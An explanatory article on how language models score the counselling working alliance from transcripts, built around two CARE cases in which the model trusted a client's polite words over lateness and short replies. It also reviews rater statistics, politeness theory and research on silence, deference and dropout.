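# Language models that judge conversations by their wording and miss lateness and disengagement

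## How a language model scores a conversation

A language model that scores conversations can mistake polite wording for a good relationship. In one online counselling session, the client arrived late and said sorry and thank you, and the model inferred respect between client and counsellor. *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this case as an error of its own system, which predicts how clients will rate their relationship with their counsellor. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. It becomes a model rater when someone gives it a conversation and asks for a score, usually with a questionnaire or a rubric, which is a written description of what each score means. Psychologists want such raters because clients tire of filling in forms after every session, and human observers are slow and need training.

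### The working alliance and its inventory

The quantity of interest in the late client's session is the working alliance, the collaboration between client and counsellor. In 1979 the psychologist Edward Bordin described it as having three components: agreement on the goals of counselling, agreement on the tasks meant to achieve them, and a personal bond. It is one of the strongest predictors of treatment outcomes, according to *Working Alliance Inventory*, a guide for clinicians from the Center for Collegiate Mental Health (CCMH) in the United States.

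The Working Alliance Inventory is the usual questionnaire for measuring the working alliance. The original has 36 items, and the short form used here has 12, four for each component. The short form comes in versions for the client, the counsellor and an outside observer. The items are plain statements. In the version that telephone counsellors filled in for *Attachment Style of Volunteer Counselors in Telephone Emergency Services Predicts Counseling Process*, a task item concerns agreement about the steps that would improve the caller's situation, and a bond item reads "The caller and I respect each other." An apology and a thank-you could easily pass for evidence that a statement like that is true.

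In *CARE*, clients answered each item on a scale from 1 ("seldom") to 5 ("always"), and the score for each component was the mean of its four items. *Graph2Counsel* (2026), which generates artificial counselling dialogues and has a model score them, uses a 12-item observer form. On two of the items, a lower number means a better alliance, so anyone averaging the items has to reverse those two first.

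### From transcript to score

A model rater works from a prompt, the text that the researcher submits. In *CARE*, the prompt begins with the counselling dialogue and assigns the model the role of the client. It then instructs the model to return the chosen option on one line and, on a second, a reason with direct quotations from the dialogue, called the rationale. The prompt ends with one questionnaire item and its five answer options. The researchers repeat this for all 12 items and average the answers by component. Other prompts do not give the model a role in the conversation. *DMT-CBT* (2026), a study of automated cognitive behavioural counselling, uses a prompt that instructs the model to judge how the client would be likely to answer the inventory after the session.

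Spoken therapy must be transcribed before a language model can score it. In *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,131 German therapy sessions on video and used software to transcribe the speech and identify the speakers. They then cut each transcript into segments of up to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rate each segment on one item at a time, from 0 to 100. The items measured the patient's engagement in therapy, which is closely related to the alliance. The prompt told the model to reply with only a number, so the ratings came without a rationale.

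A rubric can tell the model what to look for. In an earlier study, *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) wrote a description for every score on every item of the observer form. Several descriptions mention conduct. For example, a client who withdraws and seems only to "go through the motions" gets a 2 on agreement about the steps to take. Scoring starts from a neutral 3, meaning no evidence either way, because the researchers wanted to avoid assuming a good alliance and giving too many high scores.

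The order of score and rationale affects what the rationale can reveal about the score. Language models produce text piece by piece, and each piece depends only on what comes before it. The *CARE* prompt asks for the choice first, so the written reason cannot have influenced the score. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, had the model write its rationale before the rating. This allows the rationale to influence the score, but does not prove that the stated reasons determined it. Eberhardt and colleagues likewise caution that explanations from a language model may be informative but "are not causally linked to the ratings". A rationale that mentions only "sorry" and "thanks" therefore suggests what went wrong but does not establish it.

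A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Some researchers turn off the randomness in the model's choice of words. Others run the prompt several times and average the scores, as Li and colleagues did in 2024 with three runs per conversation. Consistent scores can still be inaccurate. The scores from GLM-4, one of their models, agreed almost perfectly across the three runs but matched the human ratings only moderately.

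### What a transcript keeps and loses

A behavioural cue is evidence from what a person does in a conversation, such as arriving late, falling silent or giving minimal answers. Verbal content is the words the speakers say. A transcript keeps most of the verbal content but only some of the behavioural cues.

Some cues to lateness or disengagement are written in the transcript, such as a line reading "10 minutes later", a one-word reply, or a counsellor's unanswered question about whether the client is still online.

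Tone of voice, the length of pauses and where someone was looking are also lost when speech becomes text. Human transcribers can add back a little of this. The psychology students who transcribed 553 sessions for *Employing large language models for emotion detection in psychotherapy transcripts* noted nonverbal behaviour and interruptions in parentheses, but only sparsely. Automatic transcription also gets words wrong. When Eberhardt and colleagues checked their software against manual transcripts of 342 sessions, they found about 27 errors per 100 words, although the meaning of the sentences stayed close to the original. The comparison does not show how well the software preserved hesitations.

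A client may also show no outward sign of being bored or of having decided not to come back, and then even video would not reveal it.

What people say can reflect their conduct, and a language model can detect this. Eberhardt and colleagues kept eight of 120 candidate items for their final scale. Most of these concern homework and other effort between sessions, which the model could not observe, so it had to rely on talk about homework. Its scores still correlated at 0.39 with therapists' own judgements of how hard patients worked between sessions.

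A model should be judged on the text it received, which can be less than the transcript. For example, a chat platform may log the time of every message while the prompt includes only names and sentences. Similarly, if a session is split into segments, a model that rates the last quarter on its own receives no information about a late start.

### Missing evidence, underweighted evidence and positivity bias

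When a model gives a high score to a session that the client rated poorly, there are at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies. The model may never have received the evidence that would have lowered the score. It may have received the evidence but given it too little weight. Or it may have a positivity bias, meaning it scores every session too high.

A model can be shown to underweight a cue only if the cue is written in its input. If a client sounded bitter but the transcript does not record the tone, a careful human reader would miss it too, so the error is not evidence of how the model weighs what it reads. If the transcript does record a silence, one can check whether the score changed as it should have. Even then, a high score for one session is not enough to show underweighting, because a positivity bias would also produce it. Telling the two apart requires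 some arithmetic on scores from several sessions.

The following numbers are invented. Five clients rate the bond with their counsellor from 1 to 5, and the client in session 1 arrived late. Two model raters score the same sessions, and their scores differ only for session 1.

| Session | Client's rating | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (client late) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
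| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Rater A ranks the sessions in the same order as the clients but scores all of them too high. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.97. This measure runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks, is 1. Adding the same constant to all of a rater's scores doesn't change either correlation, so correlation doesn't reveal a uniform positivity bias.

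Average bias is the mean of the model's score minus the client's rating, so its sign shows whether the model scores too high or too low on average. For Rater A it is +1.2. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences, which is 1.5 for Rater A. It equals the square of the average bias (1.44) plus the variance of the errors around that average (0.06). Subtracting 1.2 from each of Rater A's scores would reduce the mean squared error to 0.06 and leave the correlation unchanged.

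Many studies instead report an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement with several versions. The versions that require absolute agreement are lowered by a constant offset. For Rater A, the single-rater form of such a coefficient is 0.60, while the Pearson correlation is 0.97.

Rater B gives the same generous scores for sessions 2 to 5 but scores 4.5 for the session where the client was late. Its correlation drops to 0.41 and its mean squared error rises to 3.5. Its error is 3.5 points for the late client's session and averages about 1.1 points for the others. A uniform bias would not produce this difference, but underweighting lateness would, provided that the prompt included the lateness.

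Underweighting lateness would still not be the only possible explanation for scores that are too high in the worst sessions. Raters of any kind tend to spread their scores less widely than the people they are trying to match, which raises the scores of the worst sessions for reasons unrelated to lateness. *Therapist and client perspectives on the alliance*, a study of traumatised adolescents, found this pattern in human therapists, who overestimated the alliance where the adolescents rated it low and underestimated it where they rated it high. The therapists' average rating was still lower than the adolescents' (35.8 against 38.2), and agreement between the two was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.54. A stronger test of underweighting would change the behavioural cue, keep the words the same and check whether the score changes.

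Papers often report only some of these statistics. In *CARE*, scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o for the goal component correlated better with clients' ratings than the counsellors' own ratings did (0.43 against 0.30), but had a larger mean squared error (2.03 against 1.36). GPT-4o ordered the sessions more like the clients did, but its scores were further from theirs. Li and colleagues did not report average bias for this component, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o's scores were too high or too low overall.

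### Whose rating is the reference

All of these statistics compare the model's rating with a reference rating, and what an error means depends on who gave the reference rating. An expert who reads the transcript has roughly the same information as the model, so a difference between their ratings mostly comes from different interpretations of the same text. A participant also draws on private experience. A client, for example, knows whether their own thanks were sincere, so the model's rating may differ from the client's because of something that isn't in the transcript.

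Chen and colleagues note that clients' and observers' views of the alliance are not strongly related, and offer this as one reason why their rapport scores, which followed the observer form, failed to predict how much clients disclosed. Even therapists, who are in the room, rate the alliance differently from patients, and the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.42 in the German sessions that Eberhardt and colleagues studied. This may be partly because patients and therapists attend to different things. In the online treatment studied in *Internet‐Based Acceptance and Commitment Therapy With Interoceptive Exposure for Panic Disorder*, patients were judging the course material as well as the contact with the therapist, while therapists had only the patient's activity to go by. The researchers suggest that this may make therapists better at noticing how engaged a patient is.

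Researchers in this field use "expert" loosely. The three annotators in the 2024 study by Li and colleagues were a postdoctoral researcher in psychology and two language technology specialists with some training in counselling. Chen and colleagues used trained students and warn against treating agreement with these students as agreement with clinicians. The scale human raters use can also be coarse. For *Automated Working Alliance Assessment in Psychological Counseling Using Gemini and XGBoost*, trained raters used only the scores 1, 4 and 7, and the researchers converted the model's seven-point scores to match, which can hide a small positivity bias.

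The choice of reference can decide whether a model appears biased. The 2024 annotators gave the bond an average of 3.60 out of 5 in 79 sessions. Clients on the same platform gave it 4.07 across the 793 sessions in *CARE*. The sessions only partly overlap, and the annotators' rubric started from the middle of the scale, so the gap is only a rough measure of how far experts and clients differ. Still, a model that averaged 4.0 would appear almost unbiased compared with the clients' ratings but about 0.4 points too high compared with the annotators'.

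## Two counselling sessions in which the model trusted polite words

The late client's session comes from CounselingWAI, a collection of Chinese text-only sessions. Li and colleagues (2024) built a counselling platform and recruited nine professional counsellors and 82 adult volunteers to use it. They screened out volunteers with severe depressive, anxious or psychiatric symptoms. Each client stayed with one counsellor for an average of about ten 50-minute sessions. After each session, client and counsellor both filled in the Working Alliance Inventory.

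### How CARE learned to predict a client's rating

For the study published in February 2026, Li and colleagues used the 793 sessions that had a client's rating. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, by continuing its training on transcripts paired with the client's answer to each of the 12 items. They called the resulting model CARE.

They also wanted CARE to explain its scores, but the clients had given only numbers. So they had GPT-4o draft a reason for each of the 9,516 answers (793 sessions times 12 items), and a counselling expert corrected each draft. GPT-4o and the expert both had the client's score when they wrote. Two experts then checked 2,400 of these reasons, each reading the other's work, and gave them an average of 4.82 out of 5 for faithfulness to the dialogue and to the client's rating.

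To test CARE on unfamiliar clients, the researchers divided the sessions into five parts, trained the model on four and had it predict the fifth, and repeated this until they had predictions for all five. They kept all of a client's sessions in the same part, so CARE couldn't do well by learning how a particular person tends to answer. The reported performance is probably still a little too high, because the researchers saved several versions of the model during training and kept the one that correlated best with the ratings in the fifth part, which they also used to measure its performance.

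### How close the scores came

The table compares three raters with the clients' own ratings. The last row is for an imaginary rater who gives every session the clients' average score. This rater's mean squared error equals the variance of the clients' ratings, the square of their standard deviation (1.02 for goal, 1.06 for task and 0.93 for bond).

| Rater | Correlation: goal | Correlation: task | Correlation: bond | Squared error: goal | Squared error: task | Squared error: bond |
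|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellors | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 1.36 | 1.61 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 2.03 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| CARE | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Average for every session | none | none | none | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.86 |

CARE's ratings followed the clients' ratings more closely than the counsellors' ratings did, although the counsellors had taken part in the conversations. Its lead over GPT-4o was clear for goal and bond but tiny for task. The newest general-purpose model in the study, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how CARE would do against current models.

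CARE looks less impressive on squared error. Its error was 19% lower than the imaginary rater's for bond, but only about 7% lower for task and 4% lower for goal. The counsellors and GPT-4o did worse than the imaginary rater on all three components. The comparison is slightly unfair to CARE, because the imaginary rater's average includes the sessions it is predicting. If that average came only from the four training parts, the imaginary rater's errors would be about 1.07 for goal, 1.16 for task and 0.90 for bond, and CARE's would be 7%, 9% and 22% lower.

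CARE distinguishes better sessions from worse ones moderately well, but it is not very good at predicting how a particular client will rate a particular session. Large errors are likely, and Li and colleagues published two of them.

### The client who fell asleep

In one session, the counsellor began by asking whether the client was online. Ten minutes later the client apologised for falling asleep. The counsellor said it was okay and they could begin, and the client thanked the counsellor for waiting. Later the counsellor asked about plans for making progress. The printed excerpt ends with the counsellor's next message, "Are you still online? Hello?"

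The client's bond score was 1.25. With four items scored from 1 to 5, three answers must have been "seldom" and one "sometimes". CARE predicted 4.25. Its rationale describes the counsellor as waiting patiently "even when the client falls asleep", calls the client's "Sorry" and "Thanks" friendly, and concludes that the exchange reflects "mutual respect and understanding".

Li and colleagues instead thought that arriving late and leaving early suggested limited respect and weak emotional engagement, and that the model had considered only the polite wording. They concluded more generally that CARE "tends to prioritize verbal content while overlooking important behavioral cues".

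The rationale doesn't quite fit that diagnosis, because it mentions that the client fell asleep. CARE treated the client's absence as a chance for the counsellor to show patience, which is also conduct. "Overlooking" better describes the end of the session, because the rationale as printed doesn't mention the unanswered question. However, the printed text is cut short, and the missing part may mention it.

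It is also unclear how much information CARE had about the lateness. The researchers' example prompt contains speakers' names and sentences but no times, so the line "10 minutes later" may be a note for readers of the paper. Without that line, CARE could have inferred from the apology that the counsellor had been waiting, but not for how long, either in total or after typing "Hello?"

In the rubric that Li and colleagues wrote for outside observers in 2024, the description of the top score for mutual liking mentions a client who explicitly expresses gratitude. It would therefore be reasonable to take the client's thanks as a good sign, though thanking someone for waiting is ordinary manners and weak evidence of a bond.

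### The client who felt a bit better

In the other session, the client said they had been in counselling for a while, had slowly begun to shift their focus and were feeling a bit better. Later the counsellor asked whether the client wanted to avoid having a negative impact on a certain woman, and the client answered "Yes." When the counsellor asked whether the client wanted to avoid putting her in a difficult position, the client answered "I guess so."

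This client gave the lowest possible task score, 1.0, which means "seldom" on all four items, but CARE predicted 4.0. According to its rationale, the client had "directly stated" that counselling helped them see which areas needed to change, and had felt better after shifting focus. Li and colleagues concluded that the model had given too much weight to the early praise and missed the client's later minimal replies and withdrawal from the session's activities.

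In the printed lines, the client doesn't say that counselling had clarified anything. Unless the missing part of the transcript contains such a statement, CARE overstated what the client said as well as giving it too much weight. But the printed replies are weak evidence of disengagement. Both answer yes-or-no questions, and a fully engaged client might well have answered the same way. The withdrawal from activities that the researchers describe must be somewhere in the lines they left out.

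This session is also a less clear example of a client's words conflicting with their conduct. The client said something encouraging early on and little later, so a rater has to weigh one part of the conversation against another. Li and colleagues treat this as a related but separate weakness, in which the model can overemphasise positive or negative statements and neglect the wider context. They don't claim that the model only overestimates scores, and these two sessions couldn't show that, because their scores of 1.0 and 1.25 are at the bottom of the scale and leave little room for a lower prediction.

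### Two sessions chosen because they failed

Li and colleagues looked for sessions in which CARE's score was far from the client's, then read the rationales to look for a cause. This is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, but it can't establish how common a cause is. They don't report how many failures they read, how many involved lateness or short replies, or how often CARE scored such sessions correctly. Polite words are presumably also common in the sessions CARE scored correctly.

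CARE's average error limits how often it can miss this badly. Both predictions were 3 points too high, a squared error of 9.0, which is about 13 times CARE's average for bond and 9 times its average for task. If every other prediction had been perfect, misses of 3 points or more in 8% of the sessions would account for the whole average error for bond, as would misses in 12% of the sessions for task. The other predictions were not perfect, so the true shares must be lower.

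The researchers could test this diagnosis by having someone who didn't know the scores mark every session in which the client came late, fell silent or left early. They could then compare CARE's errors in these sessions with its errors in others that clients had rated equally low. If CARE overestimated the ratings by more in the marked sessions, that would be evidence that it underweights these cues. If it overestimated them by the same amount in both groups, the lateness would be a coincidence.

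### The pull towards the average score

Guessing near the average could explain most of CARE's error. Clients rated the bond 4.07 on average, so CARE's 4.25 for the sleeping client is close to what a model would guess if it knew nothing about the session. Always guessing 4.07 would have missed that client's score by 2.82 points, compared with CARE's 3.0. The average task rating was 3.65, and always guessing that would have missed the other client's score by 2.65 points.

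Any sensible predictor with weak evidence will stay near the average, because extreme guesses produce large errors when they are wrong. The way CARE produces scores may add to this. The researchers turned off the randomness in its output, so it always gives the most probable answer option. Most clients rate their counsellors highly, so when a transcript is ambiguous, the most probable option is likely to be a high one.

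Unlike a positivity bias, this pull also lowers high scores, so it need not raise the average. Li and colleagues don't report CARE's average bias, but their figures limit its size. If scores correlate with the clients' ratings at *r*, their mean squared error is at least (1 − *r*²) times the variance of those ratings, plus the square of any average bias. Within the five parts of the data, the variance of the bond ratings averaged about 0.84. With *r* at 0.46, the lowest possible error is about 0.66. CARE's was 0.70, which leaves 0.04 for the square of the bias, so the bias can't have been much more than 0.2 points in either direction. For task, the same calculation allows up to half a point, and both limits are far below 3 points.

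The pull doesn't explain everything, though. Suppose a model's bond scores correlate with the clients' at 0.46 and are as spread out as that correlation justifies, which is roughly true of CARE. When a client's rating is below the average, the model's score should also be below the average, by *r*² times the distance on average. For the sleeping client this is 0.21 × 2.82, or 0.6 points, which gives an expected score of about 3.5. CARE gave 4.25. Only the gap between 3.5 and 4.25 needs a special explanation, not the whole gap between 1.25 and 4.25. Trust in polite words could account for it, but so could chance, because the researchers picked this session from 793 for its large prediction error.

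Both scores are slightly above average, which is perhaps the most telling detail. If CARE had given real weight to the silence or the short answers, they would probably have lowered the scores at least a little. The excerpts are too short to rule out that something else in the transcripts raised the scores again.

### A reason written to fit the score

The diagnosis relies heavily on the rationales, which CARE writes after choosing a score. CARE also learned from rationales whose writers knew the client's score and had to find support for it in the dialogue. Its training has therefore prepared it to follow a high score with a list of friendly remarks, whatever led to the score. The rationale for the sleeping client would probably look much the same if CARE had defaulted to the average.

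Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that models' explanations could change even when their verdicts did not. They asked five small models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on which CARE is built, to choose the better of two summaries, and changed only the labels crediting each summary to a language model or an older program. For Llama-3.1-8B, between 25% and 35% of the explanations used language that matched the labels, and a meaningless badge had a similar effect to a real label. They tested summaries rather than counselling, relied on an automatic measure of wording and gave no confidence intervals.

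Putting the score first may also make it less reliable. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges normally gave an explanation before their verdict. When the researchers asked for the verdict alone, the judges became less consistent on most of the tests. In counselling, reasoning first seems to help only a little. In the 2024 study by Li and colleagues, asking the models to find evidence before scoring raised GPT-4's average correlation with the annotators from 0.496 to 0.502 and Claude 3's from 0.474 to 0.498.

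### Asking for quotations

The demand for direct quotations in CARE's prompt could favour words over silences, since one can quote an apology but not a pause.

Research on missing information makes the worry plausible. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, each with a fact removed, added or altered. Model judges then compared each note with the transcript. Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed copy scored lower than the accurate note 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed. Chance would give 50%. The researchers attribute this to omissions leaving no text for the judge to point to. Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note,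 but the more sensitive of the two methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission.

The idea goes back to *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which gave models an original text and a copy with lines missing. The models of the time found inserted lines much more easily than removed ones. The researchers suspected the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate one piece of text to another, because a gap contains no text to relate to. Putting a marker in each gap raised performance by 35.7% on average. Newer models still have the problem. In one test in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 reviewed lists of acceptable answers and beat chance by 0.28 at catching wrongly included items, but by only 0.04 at finding missing ones.

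The two counselling sessions are easier than this, though, because lines of dialogue mark their gaps. CARE could have quoted "Sorry, I fell asleep", "Are you still online? Hello?" or "I guess so" as evidence of a weak bond. The research on omissions would better explain a failure to notice a long pause that nobody mentioned.

CARE gave another session a low score on the goal component. Its rationale noted that the client and counsellor never agreed on specific areas for change, and it quoted the client's "No thanks". The request for quotations evidently did not prevent CARE from giving a low score or pointing out something missing.

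Asking for evidence doesn't generally change a model's verdicts much either. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, collected 24,000 judgements in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 chose between two answers to the same question. When the prompt required exact evidence from both answers, agreement with human preferences rose from 75.3% to 76.0% for Claude and fell from 75.8% to 75.6% for GPT-5. Agreement dropped by 4 to 6 percentage points only when the model had to decide from its own notes, without access to the original answers. CARE always has access to the whole dialogue, so its situation is closer to the one in which agreement barely changed. Its quotations come too late to influence the score, but the instruction to quote comes earlier and might still affect what the model attends to.

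All of this evidence is indirect because it comes from other tasks. A direct test would score the same sessions with and without the request for quotations, but Li and colleagues report no such comparison. They did find that training with the rationales gave better scores than training without them, so the rationales probably did no serious harm overall.

### Whether lateness explains the low rating

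The diagnosis assumes that the sleeping client's conduct and low rating had the same cause, a weak relationship, but nobody asked the client. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rationales come from experts rather than clients, and the experts knew each score before they looked for its cause. Someone who knows that a client gave 1.25 will easily interpret a nap as disrespect. The same reader might have seen a tired person and a forgiving counsellor if the score had been 4.5, which is close to the interpretation CARE produced.

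The client's rating may have other explanations. According to the platform's consent form, which Li and colleagues printed in 2024, sessions are not extended when a client is late, so this client lost ten of the 50 minutes and may have found the session rushed. The form also warns that the connection may fail. The researchers say that the client left early, but the printed lines would look the same if the network had gone down, and a client cut off mid-conversation might well be annoyed.

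The reason for the low score may also predate the session. A client who has felt disliked for weeks can bring that feeling to every session, and CARE was given only one. Earlier transcripts might not have helped, because clients often hide their discontent. Some people also tend to give low ratings.

Most clients attended several sessions, so the sleeping client's bond ratings from days when they were on time could help show whether lateness affected the score. If those ratings were also close to 1.25, lateness would have little to do with it. If they were much higher, the lateness, the lost minutes or the abrupt ending would be a much likelier explanation. Li and colleagues don't report the client's other ratings or the counsellor's rating of the session, which would show whether the counsellor had noticed anything wrong when they typed "Hello?" and the client was absent.

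## What lateness, silence and short answers reveal about a relationship

CARE weighed the evidence in the sleeping client's session badly only if a late arrival is better evidence about a relationship than "sorry" and "thanks". Research on people gives good reasons to distrust polite words, but weaker reasons to trust lateness, which psychologists have hardly studied in counselling.

### Why people are polite

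Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published the best-known theory of politeness in 1978 and reissued it in 1987 as *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage*. It starts from "face", the public self-image that people want to protect. They want others to approve of them and not to impose on them. Many ordinary acts threaten one of these wants. For example, a client who keeps a counsellor waiting imposes on the counsellor's time, and an apology repairs some of the damage.

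Brown and Levinson expressed the seriousness of such an act as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how great an imposition the act is in their culture. The larger W is, the more politeness the theory predicts. The formula has no separate term for liking. Being ten minutes late is a fair-sized imposition and the counsellor is the professional in charge, so the theory predicts an apology whether or not the client likes the counsellor. The distance term even counts against CARE's inference, because it predicts more politeness to a near-stranger than to someone close.

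The theory probably leaves out too much. When Roger Brown and Albert Gilman tested it on four Shakespeare tragedies in 1989, they found that characters were more polite to people they felt affection for, so politeness may be some evidence of warmth, at least in plays. But Yueguo Gu argued in 1990 that politeness in Chinese is a social norm as well as a personal strategy. CARE's sessions were in Chinese, and we learn little about people from words that a norm requires. If nearly every late client apologises, an apology doesn't show whether a client values the counsellor, though a missing apology would be more informative.

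### Clients who agree without meaning it

Clients also sound agreeable because they defer to the counsellor's authority. In *Clients' Accounts of Resistance in Counselling*, Rennie (1994) interviewed 14 clients about 16 sessions, replaying the tape of each session straight afterwards and asking what had been going through their mind. All of the clients were strongly inclined to defer, and they had kept from their counsellors much of what they told him.

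One student, whom Rennie calls Jack, was told near the end of his session to take responsibility for his own life. He agreed, but only because he wanted the session to end, and he told Rennie "This is hot air." The transcript would show a client accepting a task. Another student, Audrey, brought up a dream early in her session to stop the counsellor asking about unfinished homework. In a transcript this would look like eager participation. To her surprise, she did become engaged, because working on the dream gave her an insight.

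Deference doesn't always mean the bond is weak. A third student, Paul, kept his criticisms to himself partly because he feared losing his relationship with the counsellor. A rater who learned that his agreement was insincere would be right to lower the score for agreement on tasks, but would have less reason to lower the score for the bond.

Rennie's clients were mostly university students, and he didn't claim that his findings apply to everyone. Replaying the tape may also have led clients to invent motives, as he suspected Jack had partly done. But very different patients have given similar accounts. In *Covert therapeutic micro-processes in non-recovered eating disorders with childhood trauma*, patients described pretending to participate when they felt criticised or pushed, and one said she lied to please her therapist. New clients interviewed for *Opening Up* felt they needed to be good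 clients and weren't sure what that required.

Therapists often miss what clients hide. Clara Hill and colleagues (1993) asked 26 clients in long-term therapy and their therapists to review a recorded session. They found that 65% of the clients had left something unsaid, most often something negative, and that only 27% of the therapists correctly guessed what it was. In a related study extending Thompson and Hill (1991), trainee therapists and volunteer clients reviewed videotapes of 29 first sessions. The therapists did better than chance at recognising when a client felt supported, but worse than chance at recognising negative reactions.

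These therapists could see and hear their clients. A rater who has only the transcript has even less evidence, and the reactions clients hide are mostly ones that should lower the score.

### What the 93% figure measured

The popular claim that 93% of communication is non-verbal comes from two small laboratory studies that Albert Mehrabian published with colleagues in 1967.

In one study, students listened to single words such as "honey", "thanks", "maybe" and "brute", spoken in a positive, neutral or negative tone, and judged the speaker's attitude. Tone influenced their judgements much more than the word's meaning. In the other study, students heard the word "maybe" in different tones while looking at photographs of faces with different expressions, and the face had about one and a half times as much influence as the voice. Mehrabian combined the results into a formula for how much a person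 seems to like someone: 7% from the words, 38% from the voice and 55% from the face.

The studies tested how people judge liking when a single word, a tone and a face may contradict one another. No participant heard a conversation or even a sentence, and Mehrabian himself has said that the formula doesn't apply to communication in general. The result for "thanks" is still relevant to the sleeping client, because listeners discounted the word when the tone was hostile. But a text-only session has no tone of voice or face. Besides the words, it has mostly timing, length and attendance, which Mehrabian didn't test.

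### Silence and slow replies

People draw conclusions from the timing of written messages. Joseph Walther and Lisa Tidwell (1995) showed readers copies of emails that differed in time stamps. The time of day a message was sent and the speed of the reply changed how dominant or affectionate the writer seemed. The effects depended on whether the message was social or about work, so a fast reply did not always mean the same thing.

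Yoram Kalman, Sheizaf Rafaeli and colleagues (2006) measured reply times in company emails, university discussion forums and a website where people paid for answers. Most replies came sooner than the average time, which a few very slow ones had pulled up. Only a few per cent took more than ten times the average. This suggests a rough boundary between a slow reply and silence, at ten times the average for the setting. If the same boundary held in live chat, a client whose replies averaged 30 seconds would count as silent after five minutes. A rater needs the time stamps to apply it.

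In a later experiment, Kalman and Rafaeli (2011) found that a long delay or a missing reply to an email damaged readers' impression of a job candidate. Like Walther and Tidwell, they measured how readers interpret timing. Neither experiment shows whether the readers were right about the writer, which a rater of the working alliance needs to know.

Silence in therapy can mean that the client is working hard. Clients interviewed for *The unsaid in the psychotherapy narrative* identified helpful silences in which they were feeling something, looking for words or reflecting. New clients in *Opening Up* also held things back even though they believed that sharing them would help. A pause after a difficult question is therefore a poor sign of disengagement. An unanswered "Are you still online?" is a better sign because answering it takes no reflection, although the connection may have failed.

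### Short answers and resistance

Short answers are no easier to interpret. *Multimodal Assessment of Therapeutic Alliance* (Rubin, Hickson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 27 recorded 15-minute role-plays between trainee therapists. "Clients" who used fewer words per turn rated the alliance higher, the opposite of what we would expect if brevity meant withdrawal. Ratings were also higher when the emotional tone of the client's words varied more. Average tone was tested too but was not among the reported predictors, which is weak evidence against counting positive words. The analysis was exploratory and the clients were fellow students playing a part, so the findings are best treated as a warning against a simple rule about length.

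How a client responds may predict dropout better than how long the response is. Weller's (2003) dissertation, *Observable Client Resistance and Early Psychotherapy Dropout*, compared 20 clients who dropped out of therapy early with 20 similar clients who stayed. Two raters coded ten minutes from each client's first and third sessions for resistance, meaning opposition to the therapist or to the work of therapy. On one measure, 48.2% of the dropouts' responses were resistant, compared with 34.4% for those who stayed. A second measure showed no significant difference. A formula combining four of the scores classified 31 of the 40 clients correctly, but it would probably do worse on new clients because it was fitted to so few.

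Conduct can also be a better guide than clients' claims about themselves. *Client engagement in psychotherapeutic treatment and associations with client characteristics, therapist characteristics* (Holdsworth, Bowen and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 79 studies. In one of them, clients' reports of their own motivation were unrelated to whether they did their homework, but the resistance that observers saw in sessions predicted it. This result supports giving conduct more weight than words, although it comes from a single study and concerns homework rather than the alliance.

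### Attendance and dropout

Holdsworth and colleagues define engagement as all the efforts a client makes towards change, during and between sessions. In their three-stage account, motivation and the therapeutic relationship influence engagement, which consists of attending, taking part in sessions and doing homework or practising between them. Engagement then results in satisfaction with treatment and change. Eberhardt and colleagues later based their model-scored engagement scale on this account.

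In this model of engagement, attendance is the minimum effort, necessary for taking part but no guarantee of it. Of the 42 studies that defined or measured engagement directly, 15 used attendance alone, and some counted a client as engaged after a single session. Holdsworth and colleagues consider this misleading. In one parenting programme, families who attended did not necessarily get involved.

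Attendance and participation can move in opposite directions. Clients with more severe problems tended to attend more, but anxious, hopeless or hostile clients participated less. In one study, people who scored high on social desirability, the tendency to present oneself favourably, had better attendance, perhaps out of politeness.

The evidence linking attendance to the therapeutic relationship is mixed. Holdsworth and colleagues describe a good relationship as consistently associated with better attendance in their review of individual studies, but call the findings equivocal in their discussion. Xiao, Hayes and colleagues (2017) noted in *Therapist Effects and the Impacts of Therapy Nonattendance* that researchers had paid little attention to how missed sessions affect clients' outcomes.

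Dropout is more clearly connected to the alliance. *Dropout and therapeutic alliance* (2010) combined 11 studies with 1,301 participants and found that clients with a weaker alliance were more likely to drop out. Average alliance scores differed by 0.55 standard deviations between those who stayed and those who left. If the scores follow a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen client who stayed would have a stronger alliance than a randomly chosen dropout about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no connection. In a thesis covering 25 studies, Bentham also found a medium-sized relationship, but it was weaker in studies that had not appeared in journals, so the published literature may exaggerate it somewhat.

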